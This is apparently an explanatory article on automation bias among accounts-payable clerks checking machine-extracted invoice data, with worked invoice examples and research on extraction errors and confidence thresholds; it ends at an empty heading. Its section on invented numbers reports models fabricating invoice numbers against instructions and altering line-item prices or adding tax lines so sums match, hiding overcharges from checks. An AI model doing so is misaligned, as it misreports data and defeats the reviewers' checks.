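# Automation bias among accounts-payable clerks who review machine-extracted invoice data

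## How an invoice becomes a payment, and what automation bias means

Accounts payable (AP) is the part of a finance department that records supplier invoices and pays them. Clerks used to read each invoice and type its details into the accounting system. Software now does much of this reading. It extracts the data the company needs, such as the invoice number and total, from an image or file of the invoice, and the clerk checks the results. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output that one would have rejected, or miss a problem that one would have noticed, if one had worked without the automation. For example, an AP clerk could approve a payment for the wrong amount even though the invoice on the same screen shows the correct one.

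A 2025 survey by the Institute of Financial Operations and Leadership, which IBM's *What is automated invoice processing?* cites, found that 27% of organizations had no AP automation and that nearly three-quarters did not yet have a fully automated system. Roughly half were therefore partly automated, with software that reads invoices and people who check the results.

No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias in AP clerks, so the evidence comes from people doing other work. The early studies had students use a flight simulator. A recent one asked people to check numbers that an AI had supposedly read from company reports, which is nearly the same task as the clerk's.

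### One invoice from receipt to payment

In an invented example, a packaging supplier delivers 200 cartons at 20.00 each and bills the buyer 4,800.00, including tax. The buyer's system needs eight items of data, called fields, from the invoice.

| Field | On the invoice | Software's value |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Calder Packaging | Calder Packaging |
| Invoice number | 10482 | 10482 |
| Invoice date | 3 March | 3 March |
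| Due date | 2 April | 20 April |
| Purchase order number | 7716 | 7716 |
| Bank account | ending 4471 | ending 4471 |
| Tax | 800.00 | 800.00 |
| Total | 4,800.00 | 4,800.00 |

The due date is wrong because the software took it from a footer advertising a price offer that ends on 20 April. The software copied the bank account number correctly from the invoice, but the number is still a problem because it differs from the one on every earlier invoice from Calder.

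Invoices reach a company by post, by email, through supplier portals or as structured data files. The accounting system can load the structured files directly. Scans and PDFs need extraction, in which software reads the document and produces a value for each field. Optical character recognition turns the image into text, and a machine-learning model then assigns pieces of that text to fields. Either step can go wrong. The due date error occurred at the second step, where the model assigned the correctly read text "20 April" to the wrong field.

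*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes such a system in use on real invoices. An image classifier identifies the supplier from the top 40% of the page, a parser rebuilds the layout as structured text, and a large language model fills in the fields and gives each a confidence score. The system then runs checks using only the invoice. For example, subtotal plus tax must equal the total, and the invoice date must come before the due date. The wrong due date passes because 20 April is after 3 March, and checking the order of dates cannot distinguish a payment deadline from the end of a sales offer.

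In the next step, routing, the software sends a person the invoices that fail a check or contain a low confidence score. The rest can go forward with no human review, which the trade calls straight-through processing. Suppose a smudge across Calder's purchase order number has given that one field a low score, so the invoice goes to a clerk.

Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution* gives the usual reasons for having a person review extracted data: to avoid corrections when the books close for the period, to pay on time, and to prevent losses from error or fraud. The review screen is much the same from product to product. Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution workspace*, a guide to the invoice module of its Dynamics 365 finance software, describes a screen with the original document in one pane and the extracted fields in another. A message card lists errors and warnings, including warnings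 about confidence scores below the customer's chosen threshold. Clicking an eye symbol beside a field highlights the place on the invoice where the value came from. This is a quick way to see whether the software copied the characters correctly, but a poor check on whether it copied the right ones. For Calder's due date, the click would take the clerk to "20 April" in the footer, which would match the extracted value even though the software had picked the wrong date.

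The clerk can accept the values by completing the review and transferring the invoice to the finance system. The clerk can correct a value by editing the field or pointing the software to another spot on the page, or void an invoice with errors, which removes it from the queue. The guide lists no button for escalating a doubt, so a clerk uneasy about the new bank account would presumably leave the invoice in review and ask a supervisor or call the supplier.

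A clerk's decision on one invoice can affect later ones. Microsoft says that the software can derive the supplier account and item numbers from the last invoice that went through, so if a clerk accepts a wrong match, the software may propose it again. Gosmar and Zenezini add corrections to the language model's instructions and apply them to similar documents still in the queue.

Their screen highlights the low-confidence fields and lets the clerk fix them with a single click. For documents that clear the thresholds, it lets the clerk confirm quickly without inspecting each field. Review takes about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds for processing the same invoices by hand. The 75 seconds saved are a large part of the case for buying the software. The two averages do not show how much of the saving comes from typing less and how much from checking less, which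 matters for automation bias.

The cost then needs an account code, the ledger category to which the company posts it. The invoice doesn't show whether cartons belong under packaging materials or warehouse supplies, so software has to suggest a code from the company's own history. Payables Agent, an AI feature of Microsoft's Business Central accounting software, does this. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it collects invoices from a mailbox, extracts the data, matches the supplier, proposes an account for each line and writes a draft invoice. It labels its suggestions as AI-generated and stops to ask for help when, for example, it cannot identify the supplier. A person must approve the draft before anything reaches the ledger. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* adds that "ideally, users make few or no corrections before finalising drafts". That is a sensible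 goal for a product, but it means reviewers must look for errors that rarely occur when the software works well.

After coding, the invoice goes through a three-way match, which compares it with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Quantities must agree with the receipt and prices with the order, within a tolerance. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* gives the example of an order for computer mice at 40.00 each that the supplier bills at 41.00. The 2.5% difference exceeds the 2% tolerance, so the line fails on price. It also fails on quantity, because the receiving clerk has not yet recorded the delivery. Depending on the company's settings, someone may have to approve the discrepancy before the invoice can go further. Calder's invoice passes because 200 cartons were ordered, received and billed at the agreed price. The match does not check the due date or the bank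 account, and it cannot be done for an invoice with no purchase order.

IBM describes systems that also compare bank details and tax numbers with the supplier's record, but suppose that this buyer's system does not. The invoice goes for approval to a manager in the department that ordered the cartons. The manager knows that they arrived and has little reason to study the payment terms. The payment system then schedules 4,800.00 for 20 April, eighteen days late, to an account that nobody has questioned.

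### Two ways to go wrong with software's help

The term automation bias comes from aviation psychology. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied how people monitor a system with the help of a computer that is usually right. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, sorts the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

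The Calder invoice illustrates both errors. The clerk sees the warning on the purchase order number, checks the number against the page, finds it correct and completes the review. Accepting 20 April when the printed date is 2 April is an error of commission. Letting the new bank account through because no warning appeared beside it is an error of omission.

The two kinds of error were easy to tell apart in the flight simulator because, on any given event, the aid gave either a wrong instruction or none. They are harder to separate on an invoice screen that shows 20 April as the due date with no warning next to it. A clerk who wrongly accepts the date may have trusted the value, the missing warning, or both. Studies of people who check machine-filled values therefore mostly count missed errors without trying to classify them.

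Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research together with older work on complacency, meaning lax monitoring of automation that usually works. They argued that automation bias and complacency overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. In later work on documents, *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on turning maintenance flowcharts into data, cites automation bias among the people who validate the output as a reason to design the extraction conservatively. It relies on earlier research for this claim and does not measure the bias itself.

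### Counting what a reviewer misses

Each extracted value is right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four possible outcomes in a two-by-two table, shown here with a letter for the number of fields in each cell.

| | Value is right | Value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: missed error |
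| **Reviewer flags** | *c*: false alarm | *d*: caught error |

Three rates follow from it:

- Detection rate = *d* / (*b* + *d*), the share of wrong values that the reviewer flags.
- Undercorrection = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of wrong values that the reviewer accepts. It equals one minus the detection rate.
- Overcorrection = *c* / (*a* + *c*), the share of right values that the reviewer flags or changes.

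Beck and colleagues also report accuracy, (*a* + *d*) divided by all the values reviewed. This figure can be very misleading for invoices. If 30 of 1,000 fields are wrong, a clerk who catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 10 good values has a detection rate of 60%, an overcorrection rate of about 1%, and an accuracy of 97.8%. A clerk who accepts everything without looking has an accuracy of 97.0%. The two accuracies differ by less than one percentage point because most of the values were right to begin with.

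Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the true values. Beck and colleagues knew them because experts had already labelled the tables in their experiment. An AP department normally knows about the errors its clerks caught and learns about the others later, if a supplier complains.

### A missed error is not yet a biased one

Undercorrection measures how many errors get past a reviewer, but not automation bias itself, because people also miss things when they work without software. A tired clerk typing Calder's invoice from scratch might also enter the date from the footer by mistake. A missed error is evidence of automation bias only if the same person would have caught it without the software's proposal.

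Nobody can observe that directly, since a clerk cannot review the same invoice fresh both with and without the proposal. An experiment instead assigns clerks at random to review with or without it and compares the two groups. Suppose 40% of the clerks who see the wrong due date, 20 April, already filled in accept it, while 5% of those who type the date themselves get it wrong. The proposal then raises the error rate by 35 percentage points. This difference between groups does not show whether any particular clerk who accepted the date was biased or just careless.

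Skitka ran a comparison of this sort with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). General inattention cannot explain a gap that wide, because both groups had the same events and instruments.

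Students who used the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Software can improve the work overall even when its users show automation bias, and the same could be true in an AP department.

The evidence on commission errors is weaker. In six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, or 65% of the time. This figure has no baseline because the unaided group had no recommendations to follow. An experiment with invoices could have one, since a clerk without software still has to enter a due date, and an experimenter can count how often that date is wrong.

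Another comparison gives both groups the same filled-in value, but one group believes software produced it and the other believes a colleague typed it. This narrower test isolates the part of the effect that depends on the source being a machine. Comparison with an unaided group measures the whole effect of the proposed value on the reviewer, including any influence a filled-in box has regardless of who filled it. If clerks accepted a colleague's wrong date just as often, the company would still have a checking problem, but distrusting computers would do little to fix it.

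Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 participants emissions figures from company reports, each presented as correct "according to the AI", and asked them to judge whether the figure matched the table beneath it. This task is about as close to invoice review as the research gets, and the study is a good source on how many wrong values people accept. It had no comparison with people working unaided or checking figures from a person, so it cannot show how many errors the participants would have made in either case.

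Skitka also tried to find out whether people who make commission errors see the contrary evidence and discount it in favour of the computer, or never look at it. Seventy students read a scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. They made 18 choices between the two sources as the stated reliability of each varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. A second group, with a scenario about an overheating car, averaged −0.01. With both readings in front of them, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. These were hypothetical choices with the odds spelled out, which is very different from checking dozens of invoices in an afternoon, but the results fit the second explanation better. A clerk who passes 20 April probably never read the line where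 2 April is printed.

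## The errors that extraction software leaves in invoice data

Whether a clerk notices a wrong value depends partly on how it looks. A clerk can see that a due date of "2O Apri1" is wrong without checking the invoice, but an incorrect due date of "20 April" looks normal. Older extraction software often leaves garbled text, while newer models leave more errors that are well formed.

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from receipts, tickets, contracts and company filings. Only Gosmar and Zenezini tested software on supplier documents from a working accounts-payable process.

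### Two designs

The older design, which produced Calder's wrong due date, first recognizes the characters and then finds the fields. The recognition step relies mostly on the shapes of the characters, so it may read a faint "8" as "3" or "B". Misreading a letter in a word usually produces a string that isn't a word.

The newer design uses a vision-language model, which takes the page image and an instruction listing the fields, and generates the values piece by piece. Each piece depends on both the image and what tends to come next in the text the model was trained on. Those text patterns help the model recover a smudged word from its context, but they also let it produce output that reads well when the image has very little usable detail. Some products, including Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline, combine the two designs.

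Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared traditional systems with vision-language models on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong, against 5.74% for the best traditional system. Its mean error rate was slightly higher (11.17% against 10.23%) because on a few pages it skipped large parts of the text or repeated itself. A clerk would notice those failures, but the other errors were harder to see. The traditional systems mostly misread characters, while the vision-language models also replaced one person's name with another's, swapped countries, and added names to lists. In most of the swaps, the original was clearly legible. Old microfilm is very different from a PDF invoice, and the paper gives examples of these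 errors without counting them.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in financial documents. Specialised character-recognition systems made the same mistakes repeatedly, such as turning "transferor" into "transfessor". Some of the weaker general models instead finished a sentence with words from an earlier sentence that began the same way.

The contrast is less sharp for invoices than these examples suggest, because so many of the fields are numbers. If character recognition reads 4,800.00 as 4,300.00, the result looks as plausible as anything a language model might invent. The older design's errors are easier to spot mainly in names and descriptions, or when a letter appears in the middle of an amount. A misread number does tend to resemble the printed one, though, while an invented number may resemble nothing on the page.

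### Invented numbers and altered lines

*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of vision-language models' errors. Its test collection, ReceiptBench, has 10,656 document images and 19 fields, including the invoice number, date, currency, total and list of line items. About 44% of the images are purchase and dining receipts, and most of the rest are travel tickets and hotel bills. The fields overlap heavily with those on a supplier's invoice, but most of the documents are of a different kind.

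They scored the models on 2,000 of these images using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model returns wrong values or omits values that are on the page. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.74 and GPT-5 0.71. A much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 0.80 after extra training on the other images. Line items were the hardest, and no model scored above 0.65 on them. Stronger models have come out since, so the kinds of error are probably a better guide to current software than the scores.

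Wang and colleagues sorted the errors of two models by type. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with extra training omitted 849 values, misread 727 and invented 248. Gemini-3-Pro invented 516 values. Another 599 of its errors were bad inferences, such as placing a purchase in London because the price was in pounds, and 199 were format errors. These are counts, not rates, but they show that the Qwen model more often left a gap, which a clerk can see, while Gemini more often filled the gap with an invented or wrongly inferred value.

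Both models made the most errors on the invoice number. When a document had none, Gemini often made up a plausible one, even though the instructions were to return an empty value for anything missing. Companies use invoice numbers to detect duplicate bills, so if the software invents a different number for each copy, the second copy looks like a new invoice.

Wang and colleagues also found that some models occasionally changed an item's price, or added a tax line that did not exist, to make the line items add up to the total. The paper does not report how many times this happened. In a second hypothetical invoice, Calder Packaging itself has made a mistake.

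| | Printed on the invoice | Software's value |
|---|---|---|
| Tape, 60 rolls at 4.00 | 240.00 | 240.00 |
| Labels, 10 boxes at 17.00 | 170.00 | 170.00 |
| Delivery | 15.00 | 25.00 |
| Subtotal | 435.00 | 435.00 |
| Tax at 20% | 87.00 | 87.00 |
| Total | 522.00 | 522.00 |

The printed lines add up to 425.00, but the printed subtotal is 435.00, so Calder has overcharged by 10.00, plus 2.00 in tax. If the software had copied the invoice correctly, the clerk would have seen a warning that the lines didn't match the subtotal. Because the software changed delivery to 25.00, the extracted lines add up to 435.00, and adding 87.00 in tax gives 522.00. Both checks pass, so the clerk gets no warning of the overcharge.

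Passing the arithmetic checks can also make an invoice less likely to get human review. When the checks pass, Gosmar and Zenezini's system raises the confidence scores of the fields involved to near certainty. This is reasonable if extraction errors are independent of the arithmetic, since a random misreading would rarely leave the sums correct, but it fails if the model has adjusted a value to fit the sum. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, recommends reporting arithmetic checks separately, so that a coincidental match cannot hide a value that the page does not support.

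Wang and colleagues describe a related error in which, if a document showed no total, models sometimes added up the line items and returned the sum as if it were printed. The sum may be right, but it is not evidence of what the supplier asked for, and it would miss a deposit already paid or a discount mentioned in a note.

Models can also put correctly read text in the wrong field, as happened with Calder's due date. One hotel bill in ReceiptBench shows "Total Balance Due: $0.00" because the guest had already paid. Before its extra training, Qwen3-VL-4B returned 0.00 as the total instead of 79.33.

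### What the accuracy figures count

Published accuracy figures can be based on words, facts, whole documents or some other unit, and the same software can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

He et al. tested 13 systems on 9,481 facts that experts had marked on 859 pages of contracts, regulatory filings, financial statements and similar documents. The facts were numbers, dates, currency units, names and financial terms. A system had to get the details that mattered exactly right, so copying "(1,200)" as "1,200" was an error because the brackets make the number negative. Overall accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 97.2%. MinerU2.5 scored about 96% on a standard measure of word overlap but got only 54% of the currency units right.

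Experts also reviewed whole pages from six of the systems. The share of pages with at least one error in a critical fact ranged from 15.7% to 74.5%. Llama-4-Maverick, which had the lowest share, got 96.9% of facts right in the main test, but roughly one in six of its pages still had such an error.

If software gets each of Calder's eight fields right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all eight right on about 92% of invoices.

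Gosmar and Zenezini counted documents in which every required field was correct. They took 100 documents from live use, five from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type, and added the parts of their pipeline one at a time.

| Configuration | Documents with every required field right |
|---|---|
| Language model working directly on the PDF | 60.0% |
| Plus a classifier that identifies the supplier | 65.0% |
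| Plus splitting of files that hold several documents | 72.5% |
| Plus a parser that rebuilds the layout as text | 90.0% |
| Plus automated checks | 92.5% |
| Plus human review and corrections | 98.5% |

The parser made the largest difference, which suggests that many of the earlier errors came from the layout of the page. The automated checks added only 2.5 points. About 7.5% of documents still had an error after every automated step, and 1.5% still had one after people had also worked on them.

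The system also used people's corrections to improve its instructions, so the last step doesn't cleanly measure how many errors people catch. The sample is also small, at 100 documents. Half a percent of that is half a document, so the figures must involve averaging or partial credit. Each of the 20 categories had equal weight, so the results may differ from those on a normal week's invoices, most of which could come from a few suppliers.

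The paper's most prominent figure, 97.0%, is the share of documents (926 of 955) that went through the AI pipeline without being diverted to an older recognition system or a manual web portal. It doesn't measure accuracy, because an invoice that went through with the wrong total would still count towards it.

The strongest models of late 2026 read images much better than most of the models in these tests, but they are not always consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right on four tries each. The image questions covered reading text, counting objects, identifying colours, following arrows and reading charts. GPT-6.2 Astra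 scored highest on these by the stricter measure, with 90.2%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on the image questions. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was only slightly wrong, either off by one or with a single wrong element.

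Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the test from questions that earlier models had got wrong, and only 44 of the 544 were about reading text in images, so these figures are not error rates for invoices. But the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly matters to a company choosing software. If the software reads a supplier's invoice correctly in a demonstration, that is fairly weak evidence that it will read the next one correctly.

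### Leaving a blank or making a guess

Well before language models, some Xerox scanners and copiers silently changed numbers on the business documents they scanned, as the German researcher David Kriesel found in 2013. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reported that the machines swapped sixes and eights, and changed a room's measurement on a building plan from 21.11 m to 14.13 m.

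The likely cause was a compression method called JBIG2. Kriesel's *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause* explained that JBIG2 stores small patches of the image and reuses them wherever another patch looks similar enough. If a 6 was close enough to a stored 8, the scan showed an 8. Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox* confirmed that the "normal" quality setting used JBIG2 and could mangle characters. A Xerox vice president had said that the problem did not occur on factory settings, but according to Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings*, Kriesel reproduced it on those settings too.

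In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel passed on a partial remedy that one user had found. Switching from "normal" to a higher setting made the scan harder to read and left some characters unreadable, but it drastically reduced the number of wrong digits. The uglier scan was safer for anyone who relied on the figures, because an unreadable digit sends people back to the original. The Xerox fault was worse than an extraction error in one respect, because a clerk who compared the extracted total with a corrupted scan would find that they matched.

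Suppose a smudge makes the last digit of Calder's purchase order number, 7716, illegible. Extraction software can leave the field blank, return "771?", or guess 7718. The first two show the clerk where to look. With a guess, the clerk has to notice the problem unprompted, which people often fail to do when a value is already filled in. But someone has to look up and type every missing value, so software that left too many blanks would save little work.

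Instructing a model to flag text it cannot read often does not stop it from inventing a reading. Gardella and colleagues told the models that accepted free-form instructions to mark unreadable text as illegible and not to invent anything. On a patch of page with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models they show still produced plausible words, which differed from model to model. In Kelly and colleagues' test, only 4% of wrong answers were noncommittal, although the models were not particularly encouraged to give such answers.

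In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) told two small models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. On a broad test of text reading, one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered practically every question and scored only about 42%. Yao and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether each answer was right. These made the correct decision to accept or withhold an answer about 79% of the time on the same test, so the model's internal activity contained usable signs of uncertainty that its answers did not show. But classifiers trained on charts, maps and web pages did no better than chance on the broader test.

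Training the model itself to leave gaps looks more promising. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred or partly covered identity cards, receipts and invoices, and rewarded a model for copying clear characters, flagging partly hidden but recognisable ones, and leaving a space for the rest. The model scored 61.3 out of 100 on the unclear characters, against 36.1 for GPT-4o, and its performance on ordinary documents hardly changed. The damage was artificial, so results on creased or badly scanned invoices could differ.

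Wang and colleagues also used rewards to discourage invention, with the following values for each field:

- Up to 1 for a value that matches the one on the page.
- 0.3 for a blank when the page has no value.
- 0 for a blank when the page has a value.
- −0.5 for a value when the page has none.

This training cut the number of false invoice numbers from Qwen3-VL-8B from 398 to 142. False line items fell less, from 2,079 to 1,664.

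The rewards still favour guessing when an invoice number is present but smudged. Let *p* be the chance that the page has an invoice number, and *q* the chance that the model's guess is right if it does. An invoice number scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 if it is misread, so a guess scores *pq* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, while a blank scores 0.3(1 − *p*). If the page is equally likely to have a number or not, guessing scores higher only when *q* is above 80%. When the number is visibly present but smudged, however, *p* is 1, so a blank scores 0 and a guess with any chance of being right scores more. The rewards therefore teach the model not to invent a number for an invoice that has none, but still encourage it to guess at Calder's smudged digit. A penalty for misread values would remove this automatic advantage for guessing.

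An empty purchase order field could mean that the supplier printed no number or that the software failed to read one. Lonkar proposes that software report a separate status for values that are absent, illegible, ambiguous or not applicable. The clerk would then know whether to ask the supplier for the number or look more closely at the page.

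## How confidence scores decide which fields a clerk sees

The confidence scores that route invoices estimate how likely each extracted value is to be right. The main studies of these scores used real invoices, so their evidence is close to accounts-payable work. The evidence on how people respond to highlighted fields comes from other tasks, such as correcting translations and searching images.

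### From score to queue

The company sets a threshold, such as 85%. The software accepts values that score at or above it and sends the rest to a reviewer. One field below the threshold is normally enough to send the whole invoice to review. Gosmar and Zenezini put typical thresholds at 80% to 90%, depending on the type of document, the supplier's reliability, the importance of the field and the company's tolerance for risk. About 15% of their documents went to a reviewer.

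Calder's first invoice might get these invented scores:

| Field | Software's value | Correctly extracted? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Calder Packaging | Yes | 99% |
| Invoice number | 10482 | Yes | 98% |
| Invoice date | 3 March | Yes | 97% |
| Due date | 20 April | No | 96% |
| Purchase order number | 7716 | Yes | 62% |
| Bank account | ending 4471 | Yes | 99% |
| Tax | 800.00 | Yes | 94% |
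| Total | 4,800.00 | Yes | 98% |

The smudged purchase order number scores below 85%, so the invoice goes to a clerk with that one field highlighted. Without the smudge, every field would have passed and no clerk would have seen the invoice. The software copied the bank account correctly, so the 99% score is justified, but it doesn't measure whether Calder really changed banks.

### Measuring how good the scores are

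Scores are well calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that values scored 90% are right nine times in ten. Calibration alone is not enough to decide which fields to send to a clerk. If software got 97% of fields right and gave every field a score of 97%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the wrong values from the right ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. On Calder's invoice, five of the seven right values score higher than the wrong due date, so the AUROC is 5/7, or 0.71.

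A company also needs to know what share of fields pass at a given threshold (the coverage) and what share of those are wrong (the error rate). At 85%, seven of the eight fields on Calder's invoice pass and one of those is wrong, an error rate of 14%. Raising the threshold to 97% reduces the error rate to zero, but only five fields pass.

### A bank's test on invoices

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested confidence scores at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. They gave two vision-language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms. They prompted the models for each field's value and a confidence from 0 to 100.

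They then built a separate score from 34 measurements of three kinds:

- **Perception** covers legibility, including the sharpness of the image around the value and whether character-recognition software reads the same text there. It also includes the model's stated confidence.
- **Layout** covers position. The system finds the label nearest to the value, then compares the distance and direction between them with those on past documents that have a similar layout.
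- **Validation** covers formats, checksums and arithmetic, and whether the other model returned the same value.

A classifier trained on fields with known answers turns these measurements into one probability. When the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability.

| | Real invoices | Synthetic invoices | Order forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, stated confidence (Qwen / Gemini) | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
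| AUROC, combined score using both models | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Fields accepted at a 10% error target, stated confidence (Qwen / Gemini) | 1.6% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 7.0% | 2.9% / 0.1% |
| Fields accepted at a 10% error target, combined score using both models | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Fields accepted at a 5% error target, combined score using both models | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |

One of their examples closely resembles Calder's due date. Gemini gave the issue date of a broadcast confirmation as 08/06/2020, with 99.5% confidence, but the real issue date was 07/21/2020. Gemini had taken the print date from the footer. The footer was perfectly legible, but issue dates rarely appear there, so the combined score for Gemini's date was only 8%. Qwen gave the correct date, which scored 94%.

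The layout measurements are weakest when a supplier's invoices don't resemble any in the archive. The system then relies on where the field appears across all past documents, which is much less precise. Jin and colleagues expect most of these invoices to get low scores and go to a person.

Extraction in this study was fairly poor, with only 52% to 64% of values matching the reference answers, perhaps partly because names and addresses had to match exactly. This limits how many fields could skip review, however good the score. Qwen got 60.2% of values right on the synthetic invoices, so even a perfect ranking would let at most 60.2/0.9 = 66.9% of them skip review at a 10% error rate. The combined score for Qwen alone let 66.3% skip it. The study is therefore a better guide to the quality of the scoring than to how much review a company with a stronger model would need.

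### Asking the same model again

Another way to get a score is to ask the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. When Jin and colleagues asked five times, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.73, no better than for stated confidence. At a 10% error target, the method cleared less than 0.5% of fields.

Asking the model repeatedly catches only errors that vary between answers. Suppose a smudged digit leads the model to answer 6 half the time and 8 the other half. All five answers will agree only one time in 16, so disagreement will usually expose the problem. But if the model always mistakes the footer date for the due date, it will return 20 April all five times, and the wrong value will get a perfect score.

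A different model may not make the same mistake, and agreement between Qwen and Gemini was one of the more useful measurements in the OCBC study. Agreement is still only partial protection, because if both models mistakenly take the date from the footer, the wrong date looks safer.

### An accuracy figure that cannot be right

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, used the same public collection of real invoices and also found that combined scores worked much better. Kumar had GPT-4o read each document twice, once looking for each field in turn and once listing whatever values stood out. A classifier then combined disagreements between the two readings with measures of legibility, position and the model's own uncertainty. The classifier's AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.692 for the model's stated confidence and 0.744 for asking the model five times.

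The raw scores ranked values well but were badly calibrated, differing from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. A standard correction, fitted on separate data, cut the gap to 3.4 points and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926. A company can therefore fix poor calibration fairly easily if it has invoices whose correct values are known. The same correction cannot improve a poor ranking, because it hardly changes the order of the scores.

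Kumar reports accuracy of 73.3% overall but 99.1% among the 80% of fields with the highest confidence scores. These figures cannot both come from the same set of fields. The test set had 267 fields, of which about 196 were right. The top 80% is about 214 fields, so at least 18 of them must be wrong. Even if the scores ranked every correct field above every wrong one, accuracy in the top 80% would be at most 91.6% (73.3/80).

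The paper's abstract instead reports the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", without giving the band's size. If the figure comes from the same 267 fields, the band must contain 106 to 117 accepted values (40% to 44% of the test set), one of them wrong. A company that relied on the 80% figure would then leave about twice as many fields unreviewed as that result supports.

### Setting the threshold

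Choosing the lowest threshold at which the accepted fields meet the accuracy target on invoices with known answers tends to pick a threshold that did well partly by luck. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) gives an example. The lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on one set of pages passed 70.2% of a new set, but only 98.7% of those were right. A threshold chosen with a statistical margin passed 54.5% of the new pages, at 99.2% accuracy.

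Jin and colleagues get their margin from a method called Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate threshold, it assumes that the true error rate among accepted fields is above the target, then calculates how likely so few errors would be if that were true.

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and 300 test fields clear a threshold. If the true error rate were 10%, there would be 20 or fewer errors only about 3% of the time, so finding 20 is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Finding 25 is weaker evidence, because a true rate of 10% would produce 25 or fewer errors about 20% of the time. If the company wants 95% confidence, the threshold with 20 errors passes, but the one with 25 fails even though its observed rate of 8.3% is under the target. The method also corrects for the number of thresholds tried, since testing more of them makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

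This guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, but only if future invoices resemble the test invoices. A batch of new suppliers could invalidate it. Lonkar also warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent, because the same mistake may recur on all of them.

A 10% error target is very loose for payments. If each of Calder's eight fields had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only 43% of invoices would be entirely correct. Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical financial and compliance error. At a 5% target, their system could accept only 28.1% of fields on real invoices, and these did not include the supplier's bank account, where a mistake could be most costly.

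Lower error-rate targets require more test fields. By Lonkar's formula, a company must test 29 fields and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. It must test 299 without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 2,995 for 0.1%.

Strict thresholds can also leave little of the work automated. The land-records system required a score of 0.99 on every field, and only 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed were wrong. But the owner's details almost never scored that high, so nearly every record with those details got a full review. Staff still gave a lighter review to the pages that passed.

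Lonkar also shows why different fields should have different confidence thresholds. Let *q* be the chance that a value is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that the value is still wrong after review. Review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If a review costs 0.50 and *r* is 1%, the cutoff is 94% for a reference number whose error costs 10.00 and about 99% for a bank account whose error costs 5,000.00. The cutoff falls as reviewers leave more errors uncorrected, so fewer fields are worth sending to them.

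### When a correct sum raises the score

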